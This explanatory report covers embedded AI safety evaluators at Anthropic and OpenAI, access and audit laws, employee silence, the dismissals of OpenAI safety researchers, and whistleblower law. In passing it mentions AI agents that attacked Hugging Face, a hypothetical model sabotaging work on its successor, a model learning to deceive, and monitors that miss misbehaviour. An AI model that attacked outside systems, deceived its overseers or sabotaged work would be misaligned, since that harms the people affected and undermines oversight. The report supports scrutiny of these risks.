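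The table compares these arrangements with Anthropic's. Evaluators at OpenAI generally publish after the company has redacted confidential information.

| Arrangement | What evaluators see | Limits on access | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic (six staff) | Internal tools and systems roughly on a par with Anthropic's own risk assessors; conversations with staff | No customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture | No veto; Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories, and METR can dispute them publicly |
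| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August 2026 risk report | A narrow review | Anthropic must approve |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI (six staff, four months) | Selected models, versions saved during training, training data, code and monitoring records | Agreed questions, models and periods; staff whom OpenAI selects | Two public reports; OpenAI can have confidential evidence redacted, but not because it is unfavourable |
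| Transluce at OpenAI (six weeks) | A handful of models, including at least one unreleased; raw chains of thought, selected tests and transcripts | OpenAI decides on requests for anything more | Transluce controls the text, apart from redactions, but can publish nothing on internal-only models |
| METR at OpenAI | Samples of saved versions, training records and monitoring records | One training run in the first phase | OpenAI redacts confidential information |
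| Goodfire at OpenAI | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Vaguely described | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers; Goodfire also publishes some |

Transluce may study a model that OpenAI uses only internally, but the public will learn nothing about that model from Transluce's report. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that Transluce's full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will therefore see evidence that legislators and other scientists cannot check.

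### Did OpenAI keep its promise?

On 12 September, after Dario Amodei used an essay to commit Anthropic to embedded evaluators, Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match him and give evaluators "employee-like access". Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes OpenAI's agreements with evaluators, because it chose credible ones and nobody forced it to, but argues that the agreements do not fulfil Altman's promise. He also points out that OpenAI presented them as a way of meeting its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that six technology companies signed in September, and did not mention the promise. He takes this as a sign that OpenAI may be retreating from what Altman promised.

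He is right about the wording of the pledge. Transluce writes that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Von Arx told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees whom OpenAI had recently dismissed, called the pledge "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. Korbak knew the subject because he had been OpenAI's technical contact for two of the Hugging Face investigators, but he was also in dispute with the company.

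OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation, that it expects to deepen the relationships over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who runs its work with outside assessors, said assessors would have deep access to the most sensitive tools and models, chosen for the safety claims that matter most. This is a reasonable defence of a pilot, but it doesn't explain why Altman promised something else two months earlier.

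Still, a specialist with the right records may learn more in four months than a generalist would from reading Slack. According to UA.News, Apollo will be able to question versions of a model saved partway through training and see which behaviour earned rewards. If a model has learned to deceive, Apollo can look for when this began, which no customer could do. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports a more serious worry from Nightingale's researchers, who think the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding. An inconclusive report could do harm if politicians or investors mistook it for evidence that the model is safe.

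Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses Apollo's right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. The right applies even to conversations with staff. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that OpenAI switched off a monitor during a training run. Apollo can publish this only if it finds independent proof or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Readers would then know that something was missing, though perhaps not what. The engineer also takes a risk, because OpenAI chose the people Apollo could interview and may be able to guess who talked.

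On 14 October METR had asked for better terms, proposing that developers allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and be open about redactions and limits on access. It added that evaluators should ideally be able to use a developer's code and computer systems much as an employee studying the same questions would. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be narrower than this proposal. (Mother Jones' parent organisation is suing OpenAI for copyright violations, which OpenAI denies.) METR came much closer to what it wanted at Anthropic, which encourages employees to treat METR's team as they would a colleague working on the same risks.

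### Redactions, money and numbers

Reuters, in an article carried by CNA, reported that both companies had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared that trade secrets would leak, and that Anthropic became more open as the talks went on. The fear is reasonable, since a report that explained exactly how a model works could help rivals or thieves. But a company's secrets can also matter for assessing risk. For example, if a new architecture allowed a model to reason without writing its thoughts in words, reading the chain of thought would no longer be a reliable check. METR cannot see the details of Anthropic's architecture, so it might have to infer such a change from the model's behaviour.

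METR can at least object in public when Anthropic redacts something, without revealing what it was. METR said in a statement carried by NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* that its report will also describe its scope and access. Public objections give Anthropic a reason not to redact too much, but only if readers, who cannot see the evidence, trust METR's judgement more than the company's.

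That trust depends partly on money. OpenAI does not pay Transluce, but it covers Transluce's computing costs and provides devices and a workspace. METR has long declined payment from developers for evaluations, though it has accepted free computing. Goodfire is harder to classify. Mowshowitz thinks its work looks much like a contractor's, and he cites a report that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly refused because it thought it could be more valuable on its own. That is some evidence of its independence, but the offer shows how closely its interests could become tied to those of the company it assesses.

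Even an evaluator that takes no fee can want to be invited back. Anthropic and OpenAI choose who assesses them, and OpenAI can reject individual members of Transluce's team over security, confidentiality or conflicts of interest. Transluce hopes to return in early 2027 for a fuller assessment, but the terms aren't settled. It has promised to publish which requests for access OpenAI refused, though a harsh first report might make the fuller assessment harder to arrange. OpenAI could end an evaluator's access without expelling anyone, by letting a pilot lapse after six weeks or four months. Transluce's published terms include no rule on who may end the work early, and the White House Accord gives evaluators no legal right to remain.

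Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security company, told Global Security Mag that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He expects METR's team at Anthropic to spend most of its time just keeping up with documents. A simple calculation supports him. Suppose six people each read 50 randomly chosen transcripts of AI agents at work a day for 20 days, or 6,000 in all, and find nothing wrong. If the true rate of bad behaviour is *p*, the chance of finding none in *n* transcripts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 3/*n*. They could therefore be 95 per cent confident only that the rate is below about 1 in 2,000, which would still allow for up to about 500 bad tasks in a million.

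In practice evaluators start with whatever the company's monitors have flagged, rather than reading at random. If the monitors work, evaluators may find a rare problem quickly. But if the monitors miss one kind of misbehaviour, the flags will lead evaluators to look elsewhere. METR and OpenAI have therefore preliminarily agreed on a second assessment, which would cover OpenAI's monitoring. This may help more than a few extra readers would.

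### Rights of access in law

The access described so far depends on developers inviting outsiders in, but in the European Union the law can now require some access. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents from a developer. If these are not enough to show whether the developer is complying, the Commission can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and can demand access that extends to source code. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a risk to the whole Union, for instance after a warning from its scientific panel. A company that refuses can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

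The developer cannot choose or dismiss these evaluators. However, the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, so it could be difficult to use against a model that an American company tests or uses only at home, like the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Officials also need enough expertise to know what to ask for, and the company may produce its next model before they reach a finding.

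Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, requires frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. According to the National Law Review, auditors must have expertise in the safety of frontier models and no financial conflicts of interest. They will check whether the company substantially complies with the Act and assess its internal controls. The company must publish a summary and a redacted version of the report, and send them to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general.

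Such an audit differs from METR's work at Anthropic. It checks a company against its own published safety framework, so it would catch a company that ignored a strict framework, but a company that perfectly followed a weak one could pass. The penalties are small. A first violation carries a penalty of at most $1 million, which is 0.2 per cent of revenue for the smallest company covered, and later violations carry at most $3 million each. Such a company might lose more from public embarrassment than from the penalty.

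The Act also requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The reporting period begins when the company knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so the rule would not have shortened the week in which OpenAI failed to recognise its own agents. It is also unclear whether the Hugging Face attack would count. One category covers loss of control over a model, but only if it causes death or injury. Another covers deceptive behaviour that materially increases catastrophic risk, and lawyers could dispute whether the agents met that description.

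California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to disclose how much they use outside evaluators and to report critical incidents to the state's emergency services office, normally within 15 days. The act does not itself require an audit. The state's lawsuit against OpenAI could reveal more, because each side in a civil case can demand documents and question witnesses under oath. But any such evidence would come late, since California sued four months after the attack.

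### The comparison with bank examiners

Anthropic likens its arrangement to banking, where regulators keep resident examiners inside the largest banks to catch problems before they hurt the public. The main benefit of being on the premises is that an examiner learns how the bank normally works and whom to ask, and can notice when something changes. METR's staff have started to gain the same kind of knowledge, and they had already reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports.

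In other respects, bank examiners are in a stronger position than METR. American law entitles a national bank's examiners to look into all its affairs and to question its officers under oath. The bank cannot restrict them to an agreed list of questions, and it pays for their agency through compulsory fees, so it can't withhold money from an examiner it dislikes. Krell adds that large banks have whole teams of examiners, with rotating staff and decades of established practice. METR has one advantage over them because it can publish its findings. Bank examiners' findings are normally confidential, and depositors may learn of a problem only after the bank has failed.

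Even large teams with full access miss things. In 2012 traders at JPMorgan Chase lost about $6.2 billion on a set of bets, although the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, the main regulator of national banks, had about 65 examiners at the bank. At Silicon Valley Bank, which collapsed in March 2023, supervisors had, by contrast, identified serious weaknesses, according to the Federal Reserve's own review, and the bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed. The supervisors had the authority to act but were slow to insist on changes.

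A banking regulator can order a bank to stop a dangerous practice and remove the officers responsible, and authorities can close the bank. Evaluators working inside AI developers have no equivalent power. If METR concluded that an Anthropic model was sabotaging the work on its successor, it could tell the company's staff and leaders, publish its assessment and dispute any redactions, but Anthropic's leaders would decide whether to halt the training run. At OpenAI, Transluce could take the same finding to the Safety and Security Committee, which since 2024 has had the power to delay a release. The European Commission can require a developer to withdraw a model from the European market. Neither a delayed release nor a market withdrawal would by itself stop the developer from using the model internally to build the next one.

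## Why employees who see a danger often stay silent

Directors, legislators, reporters and evaluators inside an AI developer all depend on the developer's employees to tell them what the records leave out. But an employee who speaks up about a danger may lose money, work and friends, while most of the benefit goes to other people.

### Leaving, speaking and staying loyal

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that someone who dislikes what an organisation is doing can leave, which he called exit, or complain and try to change it, which he called voice. Loyal members put off leaving and try harder to fix things from inside. Hirschman thought their superiors listen more closely when they know these members might still leave.

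He also saw how an organisation can make its critics ineffective. Some officials who doubted the Vietnam War stayed in President Johnson's government, and their colleagues came to treat them as the official dissenters. The doubters could feel they had done their duty, and their colleagues could feel they had listened, but the policy stayed the same. A safety researcher who is always expected to object could end up in the same position.

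People also keep quiet when nobody has threatened them. In a 2003 study, Frances Milliken, Elizabeth Morrison and Patricia Hewlin interviewed 40 employees of various American companies, and 85 per cent said they had at least once felt unable to raise an important concern with a superior. Their most common reason was fear that others would think badly of them. The sample was small and the study was not about AI, but the finding suggests that banning retaliation would not be enough to make people speak. Morrison and Milliken had argued in 2000 that employees pick up from one another the belief that speaking up is useless or dangerous, so silence can spread even among people who have never tried speaking up.

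### What an employee stands to lose

Employees of AI developers normally sign confidentiality agreements, which forbid them to reveal company secrets. A non-disparagement agreement goes further and forbids criticism even when every fact behind it is already public. Confidentiality also weakens the warnings of people who do speak. When 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter in June 2024, Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* criticized them for offering few details. Giving details might have breached their contracts, but without them readers couldn't tell whether the signatories were holding back strong evidence or had none.

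Shares give employees another reason to stay silent. Developers pay researchers partly in shares that vest over several years, so anyone who leaves early forfeits the unvested ones. Even vested shares in a private company are hard to sell, because holders can usually do so only when the company arranges a sale. Selling is easier once the shares trade on a stock exchange, as Anthropic's now do, but then bad news can cost colleagues money too. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. On the day it appeared, Anthropic's shares fell below their original sale price for the first time, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. The article may not have caused the fall, but an employee thinking of calling a reporter would have to consider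 the possibility that it did.

In almost any American state, an employer can dismiss a worker without giving a reason, as long as the real reason is legal. The worker loses her salary, unvested shares and access to evidence of the danger. A foreign researcher on an H-1B visa, the usual permit for skilled workers, normally has 60 days to find another employer, change her immigration status or leave the country.

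An employee who speaks out may also find it hard to get similar work. Only a few companies train the most capable models, and they may not trust their secrets to a researcher known for talking to outsiders. Critics can have good careers elsewhere. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, went on to found a research group and co-write *AI 2027*, a widely read forecast. But people who leave no longer see unreleased models, so their knowledge goes out of date.

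Loyalty to colleagues can encourage employees to speak up inside the company but discourage them from speaking outside it. thezvi records that Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, posted that he was unhappy with much of what the company did but very happy that he was allowed to say so. To someone who feels that way, going to a reporter or regulator can seem like betraying people he likes.

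Even employees who aren't afraid to speak can stay silent because they believe it would change nothing. Months before the Hugging Face attack, two OpenAI employees warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) takes this account from a letter by 20 Democratic members of the House of Representatives, who cite the New York Times. In late October OpenAI said that when it replayed the incident, its new monitors flagged the break-in more than 30 hours ahead. By then the company knew what it was looking for, so the monitors might have done less well in July. Still, the replay suggests that the two employees had asked for something useful, and anyone who knew how executives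 had answered them had a reason not to raise concerns.

### The exit agreement Daniel Kokotajlo refused

Kokotajlo worked on governance at OpenAI and resigned in April 2024. According to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*, he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly around the time of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most work as well as people.

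OpenAI gave departing employees 60 days to sign an exit agreement. The agreement would have required Kokotajlo never to criticise the company or reveal that he had promised not to. If he did not sign, OpenAI could cancel his vested shares (strictly, rights to part of its future profits). He valued them at about $1.7 million, around 85 per cent of his family's wealth, and he refused to sign.

Once shares vest, an employer can't normally use them to control a former worker, but this clause allowed OpenAI to do so. The terms were also secret, and only someone who refused to sign could safely describe them, so outsiders couldn't tell whether a former employee who said nothing about OpenAI was content or had signed.

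Kelsey Piper of the news site Vox reported the terms in May 2024. Sam Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares, that he had not known about the clause, and that he was embarrassed. Vox then published company documents from 2023 that carried his signature and gave OpenAI broad powers over vested shares. His signature does not prove that he had read them. The threat was enough to make people sign, even if OpenAI never cancelled a share.

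Before the end of May, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested shares, whether or not they had signed its exit papers. It also released them from the promise not to criticise the company, except where the company had made the same promise in return, and removed that promise from its standard exit papers. They still had to protect company secrets. In June, OpenAI agreed to let former staff sell shares on the same terms as current staff. Kokotajlo could therefore keep the shares he had expected to lose, but nobody had told him that when he had to decide whether to sign.

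### The four principles of "Right to Warn"

On 4 June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 others published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the letter that Platformer found short on detail. Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reports that about half of the signatories withheld their names, and that Geoffrey Hinton and two other pioneers of the field, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, endorsed the letter. All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI were anonymous. The group asked developers to commit themselves to four principles:

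1. The company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, or punish such criticism by interfering with vested pay.
2. It will provide a verifiably anonymous way for current and former staff to take concerns to the board, to regulators and to an independent organisation with relevant expertise.
3. It will support a culture of open criticism and let staff raise concerns with the public as well as with those bodies, as long as they protect trade secrets.
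4. It will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

OpenAI had already conceded much of the first principle. In response to the second, it pointed to its existing anonymous hotline. But an employee who uses a company's own hotline has to trust the company not to find out who called, which is why the signatories asked for anonymity that staff could verify.

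The fourth principle is the hardest for a company to accept, because it does not settle who decides that other processes have failed. An employee who lost an argument might think the processes had failed, and the secrets she published could help a rival or a thief. The signatories accepted that staff should first use an adequate anonymous process if one exists. The third principle has a similar difficulty, since the feature of a model that staff think is dangerous may be one the company regards as a trade secret. The dismissals at OpenAI in October 2026 grew out of a dispute of this kind.

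### OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers

On 1 September 2026, the technology news site The Information reported that OpenAI's model Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI began to look for the source of the leak. Its security staff called in several employees and asked three of them, Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, to unlock their personal phones.

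Korbak and Balesni led a 2025 paper arguing that developers should preserve their ability to read a model's chain of thought. Over the summer, Balesni proposed that companies agree not to build models that hide it. He discussed the idea with a director, a senior executive and Ryan Greenblatt, the researcher who had helped METR investigate the Hugging Face attack. The investigators found that messages to Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, were set to disappear on some of the researchers' phones. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that about a week later the company called all three into separate meetings at the same hour and dismissed them. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* dates the dismissals to 1 October.

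The table sets out the reasons as the researchers describe them. They say that they received nothing in writing.

| Researcher | What OpenAI gave as the reason | The researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Tomek Korbak | The way he communicated with METR, and his use of channels OpenAI had not approved | Talking to METR was his job, and disappearing messages are a basic security practice |
| Mikita Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations, which he took to imply a leak | He had permission to discuss the proposal with Greenblatt and removed company secrets first |
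| Jasmine Wang | She repeatedly accessed an executive's email | She had asked OpenAI to remove her access nearly a year earlier, opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it |

In a letter to OpenAI's directors and safety committees, the three asked the company to keep its promise to embed outside assessors, preserve the ability to monitor its models, let its safety researchers talk openly with outsiders, and set clear written rules for such contacts. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports that all three, as well as Greenblatt, denied being The Information's source.

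OpenAI said that the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that its investigation had found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what their letter described. Its research leaders denied in a statement that the dismissals were connected to raising concerns, said that the company never dismisses people for that, and agreed that assessors and monitoring are important (Financial Express, *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*). OpenAI also told NPR that the three had violated policies more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group (KJZZ, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). The company had reason to worry about its secrets. According to The Free Press Journal, the authorities had arrested a man weeks earlier for allegedly bugging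 its meeting rooms.

Neither side has proved its case in public. OpenAI has not said what information the three mishandled or shown that any of them leaked it, and disappearing messages make a leak hard to prove or disprove. The company said that Signal was not an approved channel, but that its use was not the sole reason for the dismissals. It also said it had no problem with Wang's access to the email account itself, so the actual complaint against her is unclear. The researchers have produced no message or witness showing that an executive wanted them out because of their views.

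Retaliation would look more likely if many colleagues used Signal with outsiders and kept their jobs, and less likely if OpenAI had dismissed people from other teams for the same conduct. Balesni himself is unsure about the motive. He believes the company dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of its interests, but part of him hoped the cause was only a bad investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*.

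The House Democrats asked OpenAI in their letter of 29 October what the three had shared and why that justified dismissal. The company may have legal reasons to say little. It may also be wary after dismissing Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 over an alleged leak. He said he had only shown a harmless brainstorming document to three outside researchers, and that the company had told him his complaint to the board about security was part of the reason he was fired. thezvi thinks the company's candour with him made it look worse.

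The dismissals could frighten other employees whatever the motive was. People who don't know which contact with an outsider crossed the line can protect themselves only by avoiding such contacts. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to outside groups or raise concerns. He is a party to the dispute, and nobody has surveyed OpenAI's staff on this, but clear rules like those the three requested would reduce that fear and have few drawbacks. The dismissals had not stopped everyone from talking, since two dozen people, whom Mills does not name, spoke to her in November.

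### The dismissal of Ryan Beiermeister

OpenAI had faced a similar accusation earlier in the year. Ryan Beiermeister was the vice president in charge of product policy, whose team wrote the rules for how people may use the company's products. She told colleagues she opposed the planned "adult mode", which would let ChatGPT produce sexual content. OpenAI dismissed her in January 2026, after a leave of absence. TechSpot, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that a male colleague had accused her of sex discrimination.

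Beiermeister called the accusation "absolutely false". According to Futurism, OpenAI said that her departure had nothing to do with any issue she had raised. The company has not published its evidence, and she has published none linking her dismissal to her objection. She could also have been right about the product and still have mistreated a colleague.

The order of events proves little in either case. A safety employee's job is to object, so almost any dismissal of one will follow an objection. A company that wanted to get rid of a critic could also easily find a rule the critic had broken, especially if most people break it. Outsiders who read about such cases one at a time will tend to believe whichever side they already trusted.

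### Who is left when the worried leave

Hirschman noticed that exit can weaken voice. When a state school gets worse, the parents who care most about education may be the first to move their children to a private one, and the school loses the people who would have complained most effectively.

The same could happen at an AI developer. Suppose that 20 of 100 researchers put the chance of catastrophe at 30 per cent and the other 80 put it at 5 per cent. If half of the worried group resign and the company replaces them with people who share the majority's view, the average estimate falls from 10 per cent to 7.5 per cent without anyone changing their mind. The worried researchers who stay may also include more people who find it hard to leave because of a visa, a mortgage or unvested shares, and those people have the most to lose by speaking. Jacob Coxon became free to speak when he gave up his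 unvested shares and left Anthropic, but his departure also left the company with one fewer worried employee.

Transformer counted eight people known for their concern about AI safety who had left OpenAI by May 2024, including the two leaders of its superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI more capable than people. Of the ten people who had contributed in research or policy roles to a December 2023 announcement of grants for such work, only three were still at the company. Four of the eight also appear not to have signed the November 2023 letter in which about 95 per cent of staff demanded Altman's return, so they already differed from their colleagues before they left. In August 2024, Kokotajlo estimated that about 30 people had worked on AGI safety at OpenAI and that about 16 remained.

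This is suggestive, but Transformer picked the eight because they were worried and did not count departures among everyone else. OpenAI had dismissed two of them, so selection works through dismissal as well as resignation. New people also arrive, including Korbak and Balesni, who joined OpenAI after their 2025 paper and were at least as outspoken as many who had left. Opinions also change. Some of Mills's sources wanted the companies to stop training new models altogether. Worry among those who stay could therefore rise even while the most worried leave. A survey that followed a developer's staff over several years could show which effect is larger.

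### Scarce researchers and "Pacing the Frontier"

Some people think AI researchers are too valuable to be easily silenced. A venture capitalist argues in Brookings' *Researchers United?* that researchers hold more power over AI than chief executives do. One technologist told him that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to build a state-of-the-art model, and that the best earned $5 million a year or more. A company that loses such people can fall behind its competitors, so its leaders have to listen to them.

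In 2018 Google's staff successfully opposed Project Maven, a contract to help the American military analyse drone footage. Thousands signed a letter against it, and about a dozen resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract and promised not to build AI for weapons. But the contract was worth little to a company of Google's size, and Google dropped the promise in 2025.

Stopping a frontier model would be very expensive for a developer. The Brookings essay concedes that perhaps no single employee could stop a release, that leaders control the budgets, and that others replace those who resign. High pay also gives researchers more to lose by speaking up. The people who can make a model more capable are not always the ones who want to slow its development. OpenAI evidently thought it could do without Korbak, Balesni and Wang, although thezvi considers them central to its safety work.

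Researchers would have more power if they acted together, as many did by signing Pacing the Frontier (2026), a petition that asked the United States government to support international work on ways to control the pace of automated AI development. It had just over 1,100 signatories at its launch on 28 July and later nearly 1,400, which Wang guessed was 8 to 10 per cent of all staff at frontier developers.

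Signing the statement was much safer than signing "Right to Warn" had been. Metz and Ghaffary report in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt* that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, were among the signatories, so a junior researcher at either company could sign alongside one of its leaders. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who now works at the AI company Thinking Machines, signed partly because the statement would show people how many others saw a possible need for coordination. Making that number visible is a remedy for the kind of silence that Morrison and Milliken described, in which employees learn from one another not to speak.

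The petition's wording also helped. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi points out that the signatories asked for the means to slow down later, not an immediate slowdown. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement, and in September their chief executives adopted the word "pacing", which Wang had coined. The petition was not the only reason for this support, because Altman had already called for an international watchdog, Anthropic had said in June that the world should have the option to pause, and the Hugging Face attack had become public only days before the petition's launch.

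The signatories asked nothing of their employers. They did not say at what level of risk a company should stop, or threaten to leave or refuse work. OpenAI could therefore agree that the world may need to pace AI "at some point in the future", as The Business Times' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks* reports, and still begin training a more powerful model a month later. Most signatories may not have wanted to go further, since a demand for an immediate halt would probably have attracted far fewer names.

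If developers automate AI research, as the signatories expect, they will need fewer researchers, and threats to resign will have less effect. The petition also offered its signatories no protection. Wang, who signed it, lost her job about two months later, though nothing published suggests that her signature was the reason. Pachocki also signed and is still OpenAI's chief scientist.

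## What whistleblower law protects and what it misses

Whistleblower laws try to make it safer for workers to speak up by forbidding employers to punish them for reporting certain things to certain people. The laws do not require anyone to act on a report, and they give the worker no power to halt a model.

### How a protection statute works

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a U.S. Senate bill, would create the first federal protection written for people who work on AI. The bill, which Congress has not passed, follows the usual pattern of American whistleblower statutes. Suppose an engineer discovers that her company has stopped monitoring a new model. She fears that the model could attack outside computers, reports this and loses her job. Under the bill, the outcome of her case would depend on six things.

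1. **Whether the law covers her.** The bill covers current and former employees and independent contractors of anyone who pays them for their work.
2. **What she reported.** She may report a security lapse that could let someone steal advanced AI, or a breach of federal law connected with AI. She may also report a "failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security.
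3. **Whom she told.** She may go to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the Attorney General, or any member or committee of Congress. Inside the company, she may tell her supervisor or someone she reasonably believes can investigate or stop the misconduct.
4. **What she believed.** She needs a reasonable belief that the conduct falls under the law. If the monitoring turns out to have been adequate, she can still have the law's protection.
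5. **Why she lost her job.** The bill borrows its burden of proof from an aviation safety law. She must show it is more likely than not that her report contributed to the dismissal. The company then has to prove, by the much stricter standard of clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway.
6. **What she can recover.** If she wins, she gets her job back with the same seniority, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensatory damages that include her legal costs.

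The list of recipients leaves out journalists, the public and outside evaluators, so it would not cover a post like Jacob Coxon's or the contacts with outside safety researchers that figured in OpenAI's October dismissals.

The engineer would first complain to the Department of Labor, and could sue in federal court if the department had not reached a final decision within 180 days. Her employer could not use a contract to remove these rights or force her into private arbitration. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026), an analysis for two groups that support the bill, lists the bill's six-year limit on lawsuits among its strengths. But nobody can sue under the bill without first complaining to the department, and the aviation law allows only 90 days for that complaint. An engineer who spent four months looking for a lawyer before complaining might miss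 the deadline.

### Dangers that break no law

According to LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, the signatories of the 2024 "Right to Warn" letter argued that ordinary whistleblower protections would not help them, because these protections focus on illegal activity and many of the risks they feared were not yet regulated. No American law forbids a company from training a model that its own staff think could kill everyone, so an employee who raises concerns about such a model may have no violation to report.

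Federal law has long protected reports of a "substantial and specific danger" to the public, but only when government employees make them. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, explain that private workers are generally protected only when they report particular kinds of wrongdoing, such as fraud. They consider a hypothetical OpenAI employee who foresaw the attack on Hugging Face and told the government. It is unclear whether current law would have protected that person.

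The federal bill would extend the "danger" standard to private AI workers, but only if someone failed to respond appropriately to the danger. Gitau and colleagues want Congress to delete that condition. They say that a whistleblower would have to establish both the danger and the poor response, and that a company could point to even a cosmetic gesture as its response. They somewhat overstate the burden, because the employee would need only a reasonable belief that the response was inadequate. The condition is a bigger problem for an employee who reports a danger on the day she finds it, as a careful employer would want, because the company has not had a chance to respond and there may be no failure to report.

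Even without those words, the bill would not cover every warning. When courts apply the same standard to government employees, they consider how likely the harm is, how soon it could happen and how serious it would be. A report that a particular model has broken out of its test environment could meet that standard. Evan Hubinger's estimate that the chance of extinction within a decade is more than 10 per cent would be less likely to meet it, since it concerns systems that nobody has built. The law is better suited to reports about an existing model than to forecasts about superintelligence, which are also harder for an official to assess.

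Legislators can also narrow the gap by making dangerous conduct illegal. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. If a developer promises in its framework to monitor every new model, an employee who discloses that one is running unmonitored is reporting a violation, but staff have little to report if the framework is vague. The EU's AI Act goes further by requiring developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so ignoring a serious danger may itself break the law.

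### Who has protection now

The laws differ most in whom they cover and in whether they protect people who report a danger that breaks no law. The table includes the general whistleblower laws of New York and Illinois, which apply to employers in every industry.

| Law | People covered | Dangers covered without a violation | Who may receive the report | Main remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Employees who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | Those arising from a "catastrophic risk": more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | State attorney general, federal authorities, managers, colleagues with power to investigate | Court orders against retaliation; legal fees |
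| New York Labor Law, section 740 | Current and former employees; individual contractors | Substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | Supervisors and public bodies, normally after an attempt to tell the employer | Reinstatement; lost wages, benefits and "other remuneration"; punitive damages in wilful cases |
| Illinois Whistleblower Act | Employees | Substantial and specific danger to employees, public health or safety | Supervisors, officers, directors, government agencies | Reinstatement; back pay with interest; limited extra damages |
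| EU Whistleblower Directive, applied to the AI Act since August 2026 | Workers, contractors, suppliers' staff, volunteers, shareholders, job applicants and their helpers | None as such, but acts that defeat the purpose of the rules count as breaches | Internal channels and authorities; the public under set conditions | Compensation under national law; the employer must disprove retaliation |
| Federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act (not passed) | Current and former employees; independent contractors | Failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger | Managers, regulators, law enforcement, Congress | Reinstatement; double back pay; compensatory damages |

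SB 53 is the most relevant of the American laws in force, because OpenAI and Anthropic are based in San Francisco, but its special whistleblower protection covers only some of their staff. An engineer who writes training code and discovers a danger may not have a job that qualifies. She could rely on California's general whistleblower law, which covers all employees, but LawAI notes that it does not protect people who disclose serious risks when no law has been broken.

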